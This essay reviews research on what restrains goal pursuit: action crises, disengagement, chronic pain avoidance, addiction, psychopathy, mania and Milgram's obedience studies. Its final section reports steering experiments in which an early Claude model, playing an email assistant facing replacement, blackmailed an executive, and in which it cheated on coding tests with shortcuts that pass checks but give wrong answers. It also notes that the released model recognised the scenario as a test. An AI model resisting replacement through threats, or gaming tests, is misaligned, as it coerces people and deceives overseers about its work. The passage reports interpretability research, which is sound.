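Psychologists call the conflict between continuing and quitting an "action crisis". According to *How self-awareness is connected to less experience of action crises*, it arises when someone has invested a lot in a goal and the prospects have worsened. For example, a doctoral student whose experiment has failed for the third time might spend her evenings wondering whether to leave and put off planning a fourth attempt, though she may still decide to stay.

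Action crises predict disengagement better than unpleasant feelings do, but thoughts of giving up are part of the definition of an action crisis. Some of the correlation of 0.36 between action crises and disengagement therefore simply reflects that people who think about giving up a goal are more likely to give it up. The same problem affects *Letting go or giving up?*, which reports a similar link in a survey about personal goals.

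*When doubts take over* (Alisic, Noppeney and Wiese, 2024) investigated what comes before and after such a crisis. The researchers sent questionnaires every six months to 2,011 doctoral students in Germany, mostly in science and engineering. The students rated how seriously they were considering dropping out, how much support they had at work, and how actively they managed their careers.

The analysis compared each student with her own usual level, because if a student always has little support and always thinks about quitting, we can't tell which came first. But if her support falls below its usual level in spring, and her thoughts of quitting rise above their usual level in autumn, the loss of support may have contributed to the doubts. Alisic and colleagues found effects in both directions. Students who lost support or managed their careers less actively became more inclined to quit, and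 students who became more inclined to quit then reported less support and less active management. An increase in doubts could therefore lead to further doubts.

The questionnaires did not cover feelings, so it is unclear whether the students became discouraged or just lacked practical help. Most were far from quitting, with an average rating of about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 6. Only 923 answered the fifth questionnaire, and students who had left their doctorates may have been especially likely to stop replying.

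*From procrastination to frustration* comes closer to showing that a bad feeling precedes the wish to quit. Among 463 student teachers followed for three years, procrastination led to dissatisfaction, and dissatisfaction led to intentions to drop out, rather than the other way around. But dissatisfaction is partly a judgement that things are going badly, which a student can make calmly. Something else, such as a badly taught course, could also have made students first dissatisfied and then inclined to leave.

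### Low mood and learning to let go

The psychologist Eric Klinger proposed in the 1970s that people who fail to overcome an obstacle become dejected, and that the dejection helps them detach from the goal. Wrosch and Miller tested a version of this idea in *Depressive Symptoms Can Be Useful* (2009). They studied 97 adolescent girls in Vancouver, most of whom had a high risk of depression. The girls reported their depressive symptoms four times over 19 months and completed the Goal Adjustment Scale the first three times.

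At the start, girls with more symptoms were no better at letting go than the others. Over the next 13 months, the quarter with the most symptoms gained about 2 points on a disengagement scale from 4 to 20, while the quarter with the fewest gained about 0.3. The girls who improved most at letting go then became less depressed. This effect was small. Earlier symptoms explained 51% of the variation in symptoms at the end of the study, and improvement at letting go explained another 3%.

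The delay may help explain why Riddell and colleagues found no link between unpleasant feelings and disengagement. Most of the studies they reviewed measured everything at one time, and a study that tested these girls only on the first day would have found no link either.

It is less clear that the low mood taught the girls to let go. Wrosch and Miller suggest that some girls fail at their goals more often, and that each failure brings both low mood and practice in giving up. If so, the practice alone might have taught them to let go, and the mood could be a by-product. Very high symptom scores also tend to fall by themselves, although the final analysis partly allowed for this by adjusting for earlier symptoms. The study excluded girls who had ever had a psychiatric disorder, so it concerns low mood, and severe depression could have quite different effects.

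### Stopping without letting go

A questionnaire can also make someone who has only stopped pursuing a goal look as if they have given it up. *You Have to Let Go Sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022) describes a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which over a quarter of participants had stopped pursuing a goal or were unsure whether they would continue. Yet they said they still cared about their goals. Psychologists call a goal "frozen" when a person remains committed to it but makes no effort to reach it.

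People with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, anxiety and depression. The pandemic could have caused both the freezing and the distress, for example when someone lost the job that would have paid for her training. The correlation therefore doesn't show that stopping without letting go makes people miserable.

An experiment by Mayer and Freund, which Kappes and Schattke also review, avoids some of this uncertainty. People with two goals competing for their time had to set one aside, either temporarily or for good. Both groups felt less conflict afterwards. Those who had only postponed a goal felt less regret than those who had given one up, and on average they continued to value the goal more. But some no longer wanted to return to it when they later had the chance, so people can postpone a goal while still committed to it and end up abandoning it.

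### Avoiding criticism but keeping the goal

Sometimes a bad feeling interrupts only one part of pursuing a goal. *When Ignoring Negative Feedback Is Functional* (Grundmann, Scheibe and Epstude, 2021) gives the example of a worker who opens an email from a dissatisfied client, starts to feel angry, and closes the browser. She still wants to do her job well, but for the moment she cares more about stopping the anger.

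Grundmann and colleagues compare four ways she could deal with the anger:

| Response | Example | Does she feel better? | Does she keep thinking about the criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal | Treating the complaint as a chance to learn | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback focus | Going over what she should have done | No | Yes |
| Distraction | Listening to music | Yes | No |
| Feedback removal | Closing the email | Yes | No |

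Research on emotion in general suggests that when a feeling is strong, people prefer to distract themselves or avoid its cause. If this also applies to criticism, people who receive the harshest comments will tend to read the least of them, even though they may have the most to correct. Once the worker feels better, her wish to improve may outweigh her wish to avoid the anger, and she may open the email again. In the terms used for the runner, anger has checked her reading of the email without ending her goal of doing good work.

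The evidence Grundmann and colleagues cite supports only parts of their theory. In one study, people aged 14 to 84 were trying to feel more positive or less negative emotion 84% of the time. In another, people told to use reappraisal during a learning task felt and performed better than people who weren't told to. Other research has found that criticism sometimes fails to improve performance or makes it worse. In those cases, people may have avoided the criticism, or it may have been vague or wrong. To tell the difference, researchers would need to record how much of the criticism people read and ask whether they still wanted to improve.

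This theory only partly explains the meta-analysis's findings on negative feedback. Negative feedback about whether a goal was suitable was associated with more disengagement, while general negative feedback was associated with much less. If people ignored general criticism, it should have had no effect on disengagement, rather than reducing it. However, the negative correlation is based on only two results and may not replicate.

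### How avoidance spreads

People with chronic pain can avoid ordinary activities for years. The fear-avoidance model explains how this might happen. Suppose a man hurts his back lifting a heavy box. He becomes afraid of lifting and stops doing it, which protects his back while it heals. After it has healed, he still avoids lifting, so he never learns that it has become safe. He also loses strength, which makes everyday tasks harder and gives him more reason to avoid them.

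His fear can also spread to movements that resemble lifting and, according to *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior*, a review of experiments, to movements that only belong to the same category. The man might become afraid of weeding because he thinks of both weeding and lifting as heavy garden work. At the extreme, he might avoid bending slightly to tie his shoes, although he hurt himself by bending right over with a heavy load.

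In several chronic pain conditions, patients show more of this spreading fear than people without pain. But when the review appeared in 2023, no experiment had shown that their avoidance also spreads too widely. Their fear alone doesn't establish this, because people may make a movement despite fearing it, as many did in the joystick experiments.

The review suggests ways to limit the spread. Healthy people who practised telling similar shapes apart later avoided fewer harmless ones, so a patient who learned to sense his movements more precisely might stop confusing a small bend with a dangerous one. In another experiment, putting people in a good mood reduced their fear of movements that resembled a safe one, but not of movements that resembled the painful one. If patients respond the same way, a better mood could reduce their unnecessary caution without reducing the caution they need. Researchers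 still have to test whether these methods reduce patients' avoidance of painful movements.

Eshraghi, Drake and colleagues (2026), in *Approach–Avoidance Motivation and Goal Adaptation in Chronic Pain*, surveyed 190 Australian adults who had been in pain for at least three months. People with stronger avoidance motivation reported that pain interfered more with their lives, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.28 on two measures of interference. The ability to disengage from goals was almost unrelated to interference (correlations of −0.09 and −0.01, neither significant).

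Even so, Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that goal disengagement is associated with less interference. Their analysis adjusted for other characteristics, including tenacity, the tendency to pursue a goal harder when obstacles arise. People who found it easy to let go were usually less tenacious, and less tenacious people tended to report slightly more interference, which may have hidden a small benefit of letting go. When the analysis compared equally tenacious people, those who let go more easily reported less interference. This finding is narrower than a claim that letting go helps people in pain, and it depends on which characteristics the researchers chose to adjust for.

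The survey is also weak evidence for the fear-avoidance model. Its measure of avoidance motivation includes items such as worrying about letting other people down, which have little to do with avoiding movement. People who worry a lot may give more negative answers to every question, including those about pain. Since everyone answered only once, severe pain could have made people more anxious, rather than anxiety making their pain worse.

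### Pushing on

Other people persist too long. Finance and business researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing to invest in a project as its chances of success decline. *When Goal Pursuit Gets Hairy* describes a similar reluctance to give up personal goals. People who would be better off quitting often enter an action crisis instead, in which they doubt the goal but keep pursuing it.

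This state has been linked to depressive symptoms, slower recovery during physical therapy, and a stronger stress-hormone pattern in runners. A runner who keeps training while wondering whether to stop may be under strain without making much progress towards her goal. But an injury could have caused both her doubts and her stress, so the link doesn't show that making up her mind would have made her healthier.

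Athletes who compete while injured are a more obvious case of pain restraining people only weakly, but a survey that only counted them would not separate those who had taken painkillers from those who felt the pain and played anyway. If 40 out of 100 injured athletes said they competed, pain may still have slowed some of them, and a coach or doctor may have kept many of the other 60 from competing.

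Comparing the two groups a year later could also be misleading. Athletes with mild injuries are more likely to compete, so those who competed might recover faster than those who rested, even if competing delayed their recovery. A fair comparison would need athletes with equally serious injuries and a record of how much pain each felt before deciding whether to compete.

The same difficulty affects the Australian survey, in which more tenacious people reported slightly less disability from pain (−0.16). Persistence may have helped them stay active, or they may have persisted because their pain was easier to live with.

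## Addiction, psychopathy, mania and obedience

Athletes who play through an injury usually gain something, such as a place in the team. It is harder to see why someone keeps seeking a drug after losing his job because of it, or why a man just out of prison commits the same crime again. Like the runner with the bad knee, he may feel no warning, not mind it, not connect it with what he is doing, or feel deterred and go ahead anyway. People seem unrestrained in addiction, psychopathy, mania and obedience to authority, but restraint does not seem to fail in the same way in all four.

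### Addiction

Many people who are addicted to a drug know that it is harming them and keep taking it. In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated use makes people want a drug more and more, even if they enjoy it no more than before. If so, the harm may bother them as much as it would bother anyone, but they want the drug more than they want to avoid the harm. Other researchers think drug use becomes a habit that a place or a time of day can trigger, even when the person knows the consequences. A third explanation is that drugs relieve bad feelings, including those of withdrawal, so feeling bad pushes people towards the drug instead of deterring them.

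All three could be true of one person. A smoker might light his first cigarette of the day out of habit and another to calm down after an argument. But habit poorly explains why someone who loses his dealer spends the day phoning around for a new one, because that takes planning. There is also good evidence that other rewards can outweigh drugs. In a treatment called contingency management, clinics give people vouchers or prizes for drug-free urine samples, and randomised trials have found that many people then use drugs less.

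Mármol Contreras and colleagues think these explanations neglect frustration. According to their "frustration brake" hypothesis, obstacles such as a lost supplier or a sudden rise in price eventually frustrate people without an addiction enough that they give up. They propose that in some people with addictions, repeated drug use has weakened frustration's effect on motivation, so these people feel as frustrated as anyone else but keep looking for the drug, without deciding to overrule the feeling.

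The hypothesis depends on four claims, and the researchers accept that nobody has fully established any of them in people:

- Frustration first raises motivation and then lowers it.
- Frustration and motivation depend on distinct brain circuits that interact.
- In some people with addictions, drug use has weakened the power of frustration to lower their motivation for the drug.
- These people still feel frustrated.

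No study has directly tested the third claim. The main indirect evidence is that people with addictions keep buying when prices rise. Economists measure this with elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in the amount bought ÷ percentage change in price

If the price of a dose doubles from £10 to £20 and a man cuts his use from ten doses a week to eight, his price elasticity of demand is −20% ÷ 100%, or −0.2. He now spends £160 a week instead of £100. Mármol Contreras and colleagues treat the higher price as a source of frustration and suggest that it has failed to restrain him.

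But he would behave the same way if his frustration worked normally and he just wanted the drug very much. Suppose an obstacle is unpleasant enough to subtract 60 from the value of getting a dose. Someone who values the dose at 40 is left with −20 and gives up. Someone who values it at 100 is left with 40 and continues, even though his frustration is just as strong.

The researchers also cite a report that about 30% of property offenders in American state prisons said they had committed their crimes to get money for drugs. They concede that strong motivation of any kind could explain this, and that people turn to crime for many reasons. They report that frustration accounts for up to a quarter of relapses involving negative emotions, as evidence that people with addictions still feel it. This supports the fourth claim, but it fits the relief explanation at least as well, since frustration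 seems to have led these people to use the drug again.

Experiments on rats allow closer measurement. Rats pressed a bar for infusions of fentanyl or cocaine, and each infusion required more presses than the last. Shortly before the rats gave up, they began to hold the bar down for much longer, which the team treats as a sign of frustration. This is consistent with frustration making them stop, but the growing number of presses could have caused both the frustration and the quitting. In another experiment, rats that showed more frustration when they lost sugar pellets later worked harder for fentanyl. The rats differed in frustration before they had taken any drug, so drug use can't have caused the difference, but the difference might have made some of them more vulnerable. The hypothesis assumes that taking drugs makes the brake fail, but it allows for the possibility that some people start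 with a weaker one.

A fair test would compare people with addictions to people who use the same drug without being addicted, since people who never use it have no reason to look for it. The researchers suggest asking both groups about their frustration by smartphone while they are trying to get the drug. If addicted and non-addicted people who want the drug equally strongly give up at the same level of frustration, the hypothesis is wrong for those people. If the ones who persist report little frustration, their problem is that they don't feel enough frustration, rather than that frustration fails to stop them. If frustration never makes the non-addicted users give up, addiction can't be explained as a loss of that effect.

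The researchers expect to find the failure only in some people with addictions, and not equally for every drug or phase of addiction, so they could blame a negative result on having tested the wrong people. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance how to recognise someone whose brake has failed. They hope to find a behavioural marker for this, similar to the rats' long presses.

### Psychopathy and the fear of punishment

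Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Researchers often measure it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, on which a trained rater scores 20 items using an interview and official records. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (Marsh, 2013) estimates that its extreme form affects 1–2% of people but as many as half of violent offenders. Offenders with psychopathy are particularly likely to reoffend, which suggests that the prospect of punishment does little to deter them.

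In 1957, the psychologist David Lykken published a study of this problem that used a "mental maze". At each of the maze's 20 steps, players chose among four options. One took them to the next step, and one of the three wrong options gave an electric shock. Players could therefore learn the route without learning to avoid the shocks. *SPR Award, 1998*, a tribute to Lykken from the Society for Psychophysiological Research, reports that people with psychopathy learned the route as quickly as the others but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Psychologists call this a deficit in passive avoidance, which means avoiding harm by not doing something.

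Lykken also found that people with psychopathy sweated less when they expected a shock. He concluded that they fail to become afraid of punishment, so nothing restrains their desire for a reward. Of the four failures, this is the one in which the warning signal is absent.

Many later studies have found the same weak sweating response. Hare introduced a version in which a countdown warns of the coming shock. According to *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, some studies have also found that psychopathic offenders sweat less in response to the shock or noise itself. For these offenders, the punishment may be less unpleasant as well as less frightening. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026) similarly reports that members of the public with more psychopathic traits tolerate more pain.

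Sweating is not the same as fear, though. Marsh writes that a bank robber told Hare he didn't really understand what other people meant by "fear" and couldn't see why a cashier he was robbing had vomited. Two adolescents with psychopathic traits told Marsh's team they had never been afraid. But earlier reviews and meta-analyses found no overall difference in how much fear people with psychopathy report, according to Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025) in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, the men whose skin responded least to faces that signalled something unpleasant still rated those faces as more negative than the other faces. The researchers thought some of these men might have been imitating a normal reaction.

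### Missing the warning

The psychologist Joseph Newman proposed instead that people with psychopathy can respond to a threat but miss it when they are concentrating on something else. He and David Kosson tested 60 white male prisoners in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986). The men had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. In one version, they won money by responding at the right times and lost it by responding at the wrong times. In the other, they could only lose money, either by responding at the wrong times or by failing to respond at the right times.

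The prisoners with psychopathy responded at the wrong times more often than the other prisoners when they could win money as well as lose it, but did equally well when their only goal was to avoid losing it. If they were simply less afraid of punishment, they should have done worse in both versions. The results fit Newman's explanation, but they would also fit if these prisoners noticed the risk and cared more about winning. With only 60 men, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the version where they could only lose money.

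A later experiment controlled attention more directly. The experimenters measured fear in 87 prisoners by how hard they blinked at a sudden noise, because people blink harder when they expect a shock. Each prisoner saw a letter and a coloured box, and a red box meant that a shock might follow. In some rounds the prisoners had to attend to the colour, and in others to whether the letter was upper or lower case. *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* reports that men with psychopathy showed a weaker fear response only when they had to attend to the letter and it appeared before the box. They responded normally when they had to attend to the colour.

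This is hard to reconcile with a general lack of fear, because the same people were afraid in one condition and much less so in another. A burglar who is already focused on a laptop might not notice a light going on upstairs in time to change what he does, although the light would have frightened him if he had been watching for it.

Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, also found normal fear. They showed 19 prisoners with psychopathy and 31 others two pictures, one of which always ended with a shock. The men with psychopathy learned which picture to fear. Those with little everyday anxiety, who should be the most fearless according to Lykken, sweated in anticipation. The group with psychopathy also had a stronger amygdala response than the others. Newman would have expected a normal response, because the prisoners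 had to keep rating how likely a shock was, which kept their attention on the threat.

Meta-analyses do not clearly favor either theory. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, combined 94 samples with 7,340 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and the difficulties Newman predicted, which means psychopathy accounted for about 4% of the variation in performance. They also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished, and several well-replicated findings that Newman's theory did not explain. Eisenbarth and colleagues found no association between psychopathy and performance on emotional tasks. However, their analysis included only eight studies and left out measures of sweating and brain activity, which are the main evidence for Lykken's theory.

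### The comparison with amygdala damage

Marsh compares psychopathy with damage to the amygdala, since both can weaken the body's reaction to a coming threat and make it harder to recognise fear in other people. Lykken linked psychopathy to fearlessness, but fearlessness has not made patient S.M. callous. She walked back to the park where a man had held a knife to her throat. Korn and colleagues report that the twins with amygdala damage who played the predator game had no psychiatric disorder. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, people with such damage were as willing as others to empathise with strangers. Losing fear may make people less careful, but it does not seem to be enough to make them psychopathic.

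People with psychopathy also have other strong feelings. Marsh reports that they get angry at least as easily as other people, especially when something blocks their goals, and are at least as excited by rewards. Some may even enjoy fear, in which case the signal would be present but not unpleasant. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* links psychopathic traits to enjoying frightening things. Others may fail to learn from the signal. PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes* describes a study in which people with more of these traits quickly returned to their earlier beliefs after a painful result.

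Thrill-seeking is not a reliable sign of fearlessness either. In *Examining the Association between Psychopathic Traits and Fearlessness*, Maurer, Anderson and colleagues (2024) gave questionnaires to 220 boys in a maximum-security institution. Boys with more psychopathic traits were more impulsive but less interested in physically dangerous activities such as flying a plane. The questionnaire asked what they would like to do, so a boy could lack interest for reasons other than fear. Still, someone who had never been afraid should be at least as attracted to such activities as other people.

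Nearly all of these studies compare people who already differ in many ways. Epstein, Poythress and Brandon found in *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning* that intelligence confounded the link between psychopathic traits and errors in avoiding punishment, so a man could make more mistakes because he found the task harder. The experiments that shifted people's attention are better evidence about causes, but they explain only blinking in a laboratory. Nobody has shown that the same lapse of attention led these men to commit their crimes.

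### Mania

Mania, usually part of bipolar disorder, is a state in which a person is unusually elated or irritable and has far more energy than normal for a week or more. A woman in a manic episode might start three businesses in a fortnight, spend her savings on stock for them and sleep three hours a night. Psychiatrists diagnose mania partly from increased goal-directed activity and reckless acts like these. People who don't show these signs are less likely to be diagnosed, so it is unsurprising that manic people pursue goals harder and neglect risks.

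Events before an episode are more informative. In 2000, the psychologist Sheri Johnson and her colleagues reported on repeated interviews with 43 people with bipolar disorder. Manic symptoms increased in the two months after someone reached an important goal, but depressive symptoms did not change. In the diary study of coasting, people with bipolar disorder eased off less than others after doing well, so mania could involve losing the check that feeling good about progress normally puts on effort. But the diary study compared people with and without a diagnosis, not people during and after a manic episode. In Johnson's study, people in the early stages of mania may have reached more goals because they already had more energy.

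People with bipolar disorder also tend to describe themselves as more responsive to rewards, even between episodes. Past episodes or medication could have caused this difference. Lauren Alloy and her colleagues partly avoided this problem by following adolescents who had not developed the disorder, and found that those who were very sensitive to rewards were more likely to develop it later. The sensitivity therefore came before the disorder, though the same genes could cause both.

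Manic people often still have bad feelings. Some are mainly irritable, and roughly a third of manic episodes include depressive symptoms. A man can be furious with his bank, in tears about his marriage and still certain that his new company will succeed. He may lack the more specific worry that his plan will go wrong. If so, an observer who asked only whether he felt bad would not notice that this worry was missing.

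A 2001 experiment by Fionnuala Murphy and colleagues gives some support to the idea that manic people neglect risks they can see. Participants guessed which of two colours hid a token, with the odds for each colour shown on screen. Manic patients chose the less likely colour more often than healthy people did, and the most severely ill patients did so most often. Because they didn't have to learn the odds, a failure to link actions with outcomes cannot easily explain their choices, but poor concentration or medication could. To test whether a lack of worry is responsible, researchers would need to measure how worried patients are about a particular risk, both during an episode and after it.

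### Milgram's obedience experiments

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran an experiment in which many ordinary people kept doing something they felt terrible about. He recruited 40 men around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he said was a study of memory. Each man was told to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and going up by 15 each time, to a maximum of 450. The other person was an actor in the next room and received no shocks. At 300 volts the actor pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the man giving the shocks hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

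Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375. Milgram described men who sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin. Fourteen of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, and three had uncontrollable seizures. When he asked how painful the last shocks they had given were, most rated them near the top of the scale.

These men seemed to have every part of a working check. They felt bad, disliked the feeling, and knew which action was causing it. They also did not want to hurt anyone. When Milgram let another 40 people choose the voltage themselves, only one went to 450 volts. Fewer people went to the maximum when the victim was in the same room (40%) or when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone (about a fifth). Because Milgram changed the situation himself, these results are better evidence about causes than a comparison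 between obedient and disobedient people. They suggest that the experimenter's presence kept people going despite their distress.

The writer and psychologist Gina Perry later listened to recordings of the experiments in Milgram's archive at Yale University. She found that the experimenter often departed from his script and put more pressure on people than Milgram had reported. Many participants had also doubted that the shocks were real. In a later questionnaire from Milgram, only 56% said they had fully believed the other person was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had thought so despite some doubts. In a 2020 paper, Perry and three colleagues reanalyzed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant and found that people who were convinced the shocks were real tended to stop sooner.

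Someone who thinks nobody is being hurt has much less reluctance to overcome. But people who had gone to 450 volts also had a good reason to say afterwards that they had never believed the shocks were real. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied interviews recorded minutes after the experiment, when participants had had less time to invent excuses. Of the obedient participants, 72% said at some point that the other person had not really been harmed, often because they trusted that the experimenter would otherwise have stopped the session. They could have been sincerely distressed by the cries from the next room and still have trusted that everything was under control.

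Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the participants continued because they believed in the value of the research and wanted to help the scientist, not because they were obeying orders. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, everyone who heard the fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order, refused to go on. But only people who had already resisted three times heard it, which weakens the evidence. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore ran an online experiment in which each person heard just one of the phrases while doing the increasingly unpleasant task of choosing insulting words for groups of people. An appeal to the needs of the experiment kept people going longer than a direct order did. Choosing an insult is far milder than giving someone a shock, but the result suggests that people put up with discomfort for a goal they shared with the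 experimenter, much as the volunteers in the joystick experiments accepted pain for lottery tickets.

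## Experiments on emotion-like and pain-like signals in artificial agents

Milgram could change the situation his participants faced, but he couldn't directly turn their distress up or down to see whether it affected what they did. Experimenters can strengthen or weaken one internal signal in an artificial agent (a computer system that selects actions towards a goal), keep the task and instructions the same, and count how often the agent acts differently. This measures the signal's effect on behavior whether or not the agent feels anything.

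### Built-in punishment and fear signals

Some researchers have built a warning signal into reinforcement-learning programs, which use rules like the prediction-error rule. Most such programs treat a punishment as a negative reward and add everything up into one score. In 2017, Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour proposed an algorithm called MaxPain, which makes two separate predictions for each action, the best reward it could lead to and the worst harm. It then combines them, roughly as follows:

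score = w × best predicted reward − (1 − w) × worst predicted harm

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.5. A short path along a cliff with a best reward of 10 and a worst harm of 12 scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1. A longer path with a best reward of 8 and a worst harm of 2 scores 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, so the program takes the longer path. A program that scored paths only by their best reward would take the cliff path. In simple simulated tasks, MaxPain behaved much more safely than a standard program early in learning, when mistakes are most common.

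In 2016, Zachary Lipton and his colleagues tried to stop programs from forgetting dangers they had learned to avoid. Once a program stops encountering a catastrophe, new experience can overwrite what it learned, and it may repeat the mistake. They added a second network that estimated how likely a catastrophe was within the next few steps, and penalized the program in proportion to that estimate. They called the penalty "intrinsic fear". In simple games, programs with the penalty had fewer catastrophes.

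Both signals discourage actions without blocking them. They restrain the program because its designers wrote an equation that subtracts harm. Nobody writes such an equation for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, so researchers have to look for emotion-like signals inside the model and test what they do.

### Finding emotion patterns in Claude

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. Information about a writer's emotion helps with this, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play the part of a helpful assistant. For each word it processes, the model produces long lists of numbers, which make up its internal activity.

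Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the leading models of the AI company Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each emotion, without using the word itself. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity:

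pattern for "afraid" = average activity in the "afraid" stories − average activity across all the emotions

The researchers also removed features that were common in unemotional text. The resulting patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, for example, the "afraid" pattern gets stronger as the stated dose rises to a dangerous level, even if the rest of the message stays the same.

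Researchers test whether a pattern affects behaviour by adding it to the model's internal activations or subtracting it, which they call steering. Sofroniew and colleagues first had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rank the activities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

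### Blackmail and cheating

In a more serious test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge was having an affair, which Alex could threaten to expose. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of its activity.

| Change to the model's activity | Runs with blackmail |
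|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

These rates come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, so 22% is not an estimate of how the released model behaves. The released model recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone in it.

The "desperate" pattern made the model try harder to avoid replacement. The "nervous" pattern seems to have restrained it, since subtracting that pattern raised the rate of blackmail. Without steering, the model usually expressed some moral concern even when it went on to blackmail the executive. When the "nervous" pattern was reduced, it wrote confidently and expressed few reservations. This resembles the result of the predator game, in which an anti-anxiety drug made players bolder. But the "nervous" pattern comes from stories about nervous characters,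 who tend to hesitate, so subtracting it may have changed the sort of character the model was portraying without removing anything that works like anxiety in a person.

A small increase in the "angry" signal raised the rate of blackmail, but larger increases lowered it again. At a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. Strongly suppressing "calm" often had the same result. The researchers didn't count these disclosures as blackmail, so a lower rate doesn't always mean the model behaved better.

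Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an emotion's pleasantness or unpleasantness can't by itself explain its effect. The result is also evidence against the idea that any disturbance to the model's activity makes blackmail more likely.

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One was to add up a list of 100,000 numbers about five times faster than the normal method allows. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula would pass the test but give wrong answers for other lists. Across these tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. As "calm" increased, cheating fell from about 65% to 10%.

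In a run without steering, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed the test, then faded after a cheat worked. People also briefly try harder when something blocks a reward. The model's equivalent of giving up was to report that the time limit was unrealistic, which it did less often as the "desperate" pattern increased.

Suppressing "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but changing a pattern did not always leave such obvious signs in the text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that adding "desperate" sometimes led to cheating with composed, methodical reasoning. Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns directly, so that a surge in "desperate" could prompt a closer look at what the model is doing.

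### Whether the patterns are emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning that they influence the model's behaviour much as an emotion might influence a person's, but they do not claim that the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this term claims too much. They argue that emotions have two functions, helping people interpret a situation and reorganising how they respond to it. When people are frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they decide faster, and their bodies prepare to act, and these changes last for the whole episode.

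Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets situations flexibly, but they object that it has a consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas in the brain the same emotion can involve different activity on different occasions. This objection is fairly weak because the researchers studying Claude produced each pattern by averaging across 1,200 stories, and an average can be stable even if the individual cases vary a lot. Goldenberg and Gross also rely on the constructionist side of an unsettled debate about human emotion.

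Their second, stronger objection is that Claude's patterns change what it writes in the same way as any other part of the context, without narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or shifting its motivation. Sofroniew and colleagues had already conceded part of this, because they found no lasting emotional state in the model. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters most for the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. When the team tried to find a pattern that tracked one speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, the result did not hold up on ordinary text.

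*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) responds that a language model can look back at emotion patterns from earlier in a conversation, which may have much the same effect as a lasting state. The blackmail experiment can't settle this. The researchers kept the steering on throughout each run, so the experiment shows what a lasting increase in "desperate" would do, but not whether the model would maintain one by itself.

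Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. They think a crowd facing a threat can have a collective fear that no single person contains, and they would accept similar evidence from a language model. Researchers would need to show that an emotion pattern causes lasting changes in several kinds of processing, such as what the model attends to and how quickly it decides. Researchers can study whether a pattern restrains the pursuit of a goal without settling whether it is an emotion, because restraint is an effect on behaviour.

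### Points and described pain

Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a text game that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and the London School of Economics gave to several language models in 2024. The models were told to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and received the number of points they chose. In some versions, the instructions added that choosing 3 would cause momentary pain, with a stated intensity from 1 to 10. Some models chose a lower number instead, and did so more often as the stated intensity increased.

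The pain existed only as a sentence in the instructions. The choices resemble those of a person weighing pain as a drawback, but a model could avoid the pain because people in its training text do, or because it treated the warning as a hint about which number to choose.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied what happens inside one small model, Gemma-2-9B, as it plays. The model almost never chose 3 when described pain came with it. Since 3 was worth only one point more than 2, these choices don't show whether the pain ruled out 3 regardless of points or just outweighed the one extra point.

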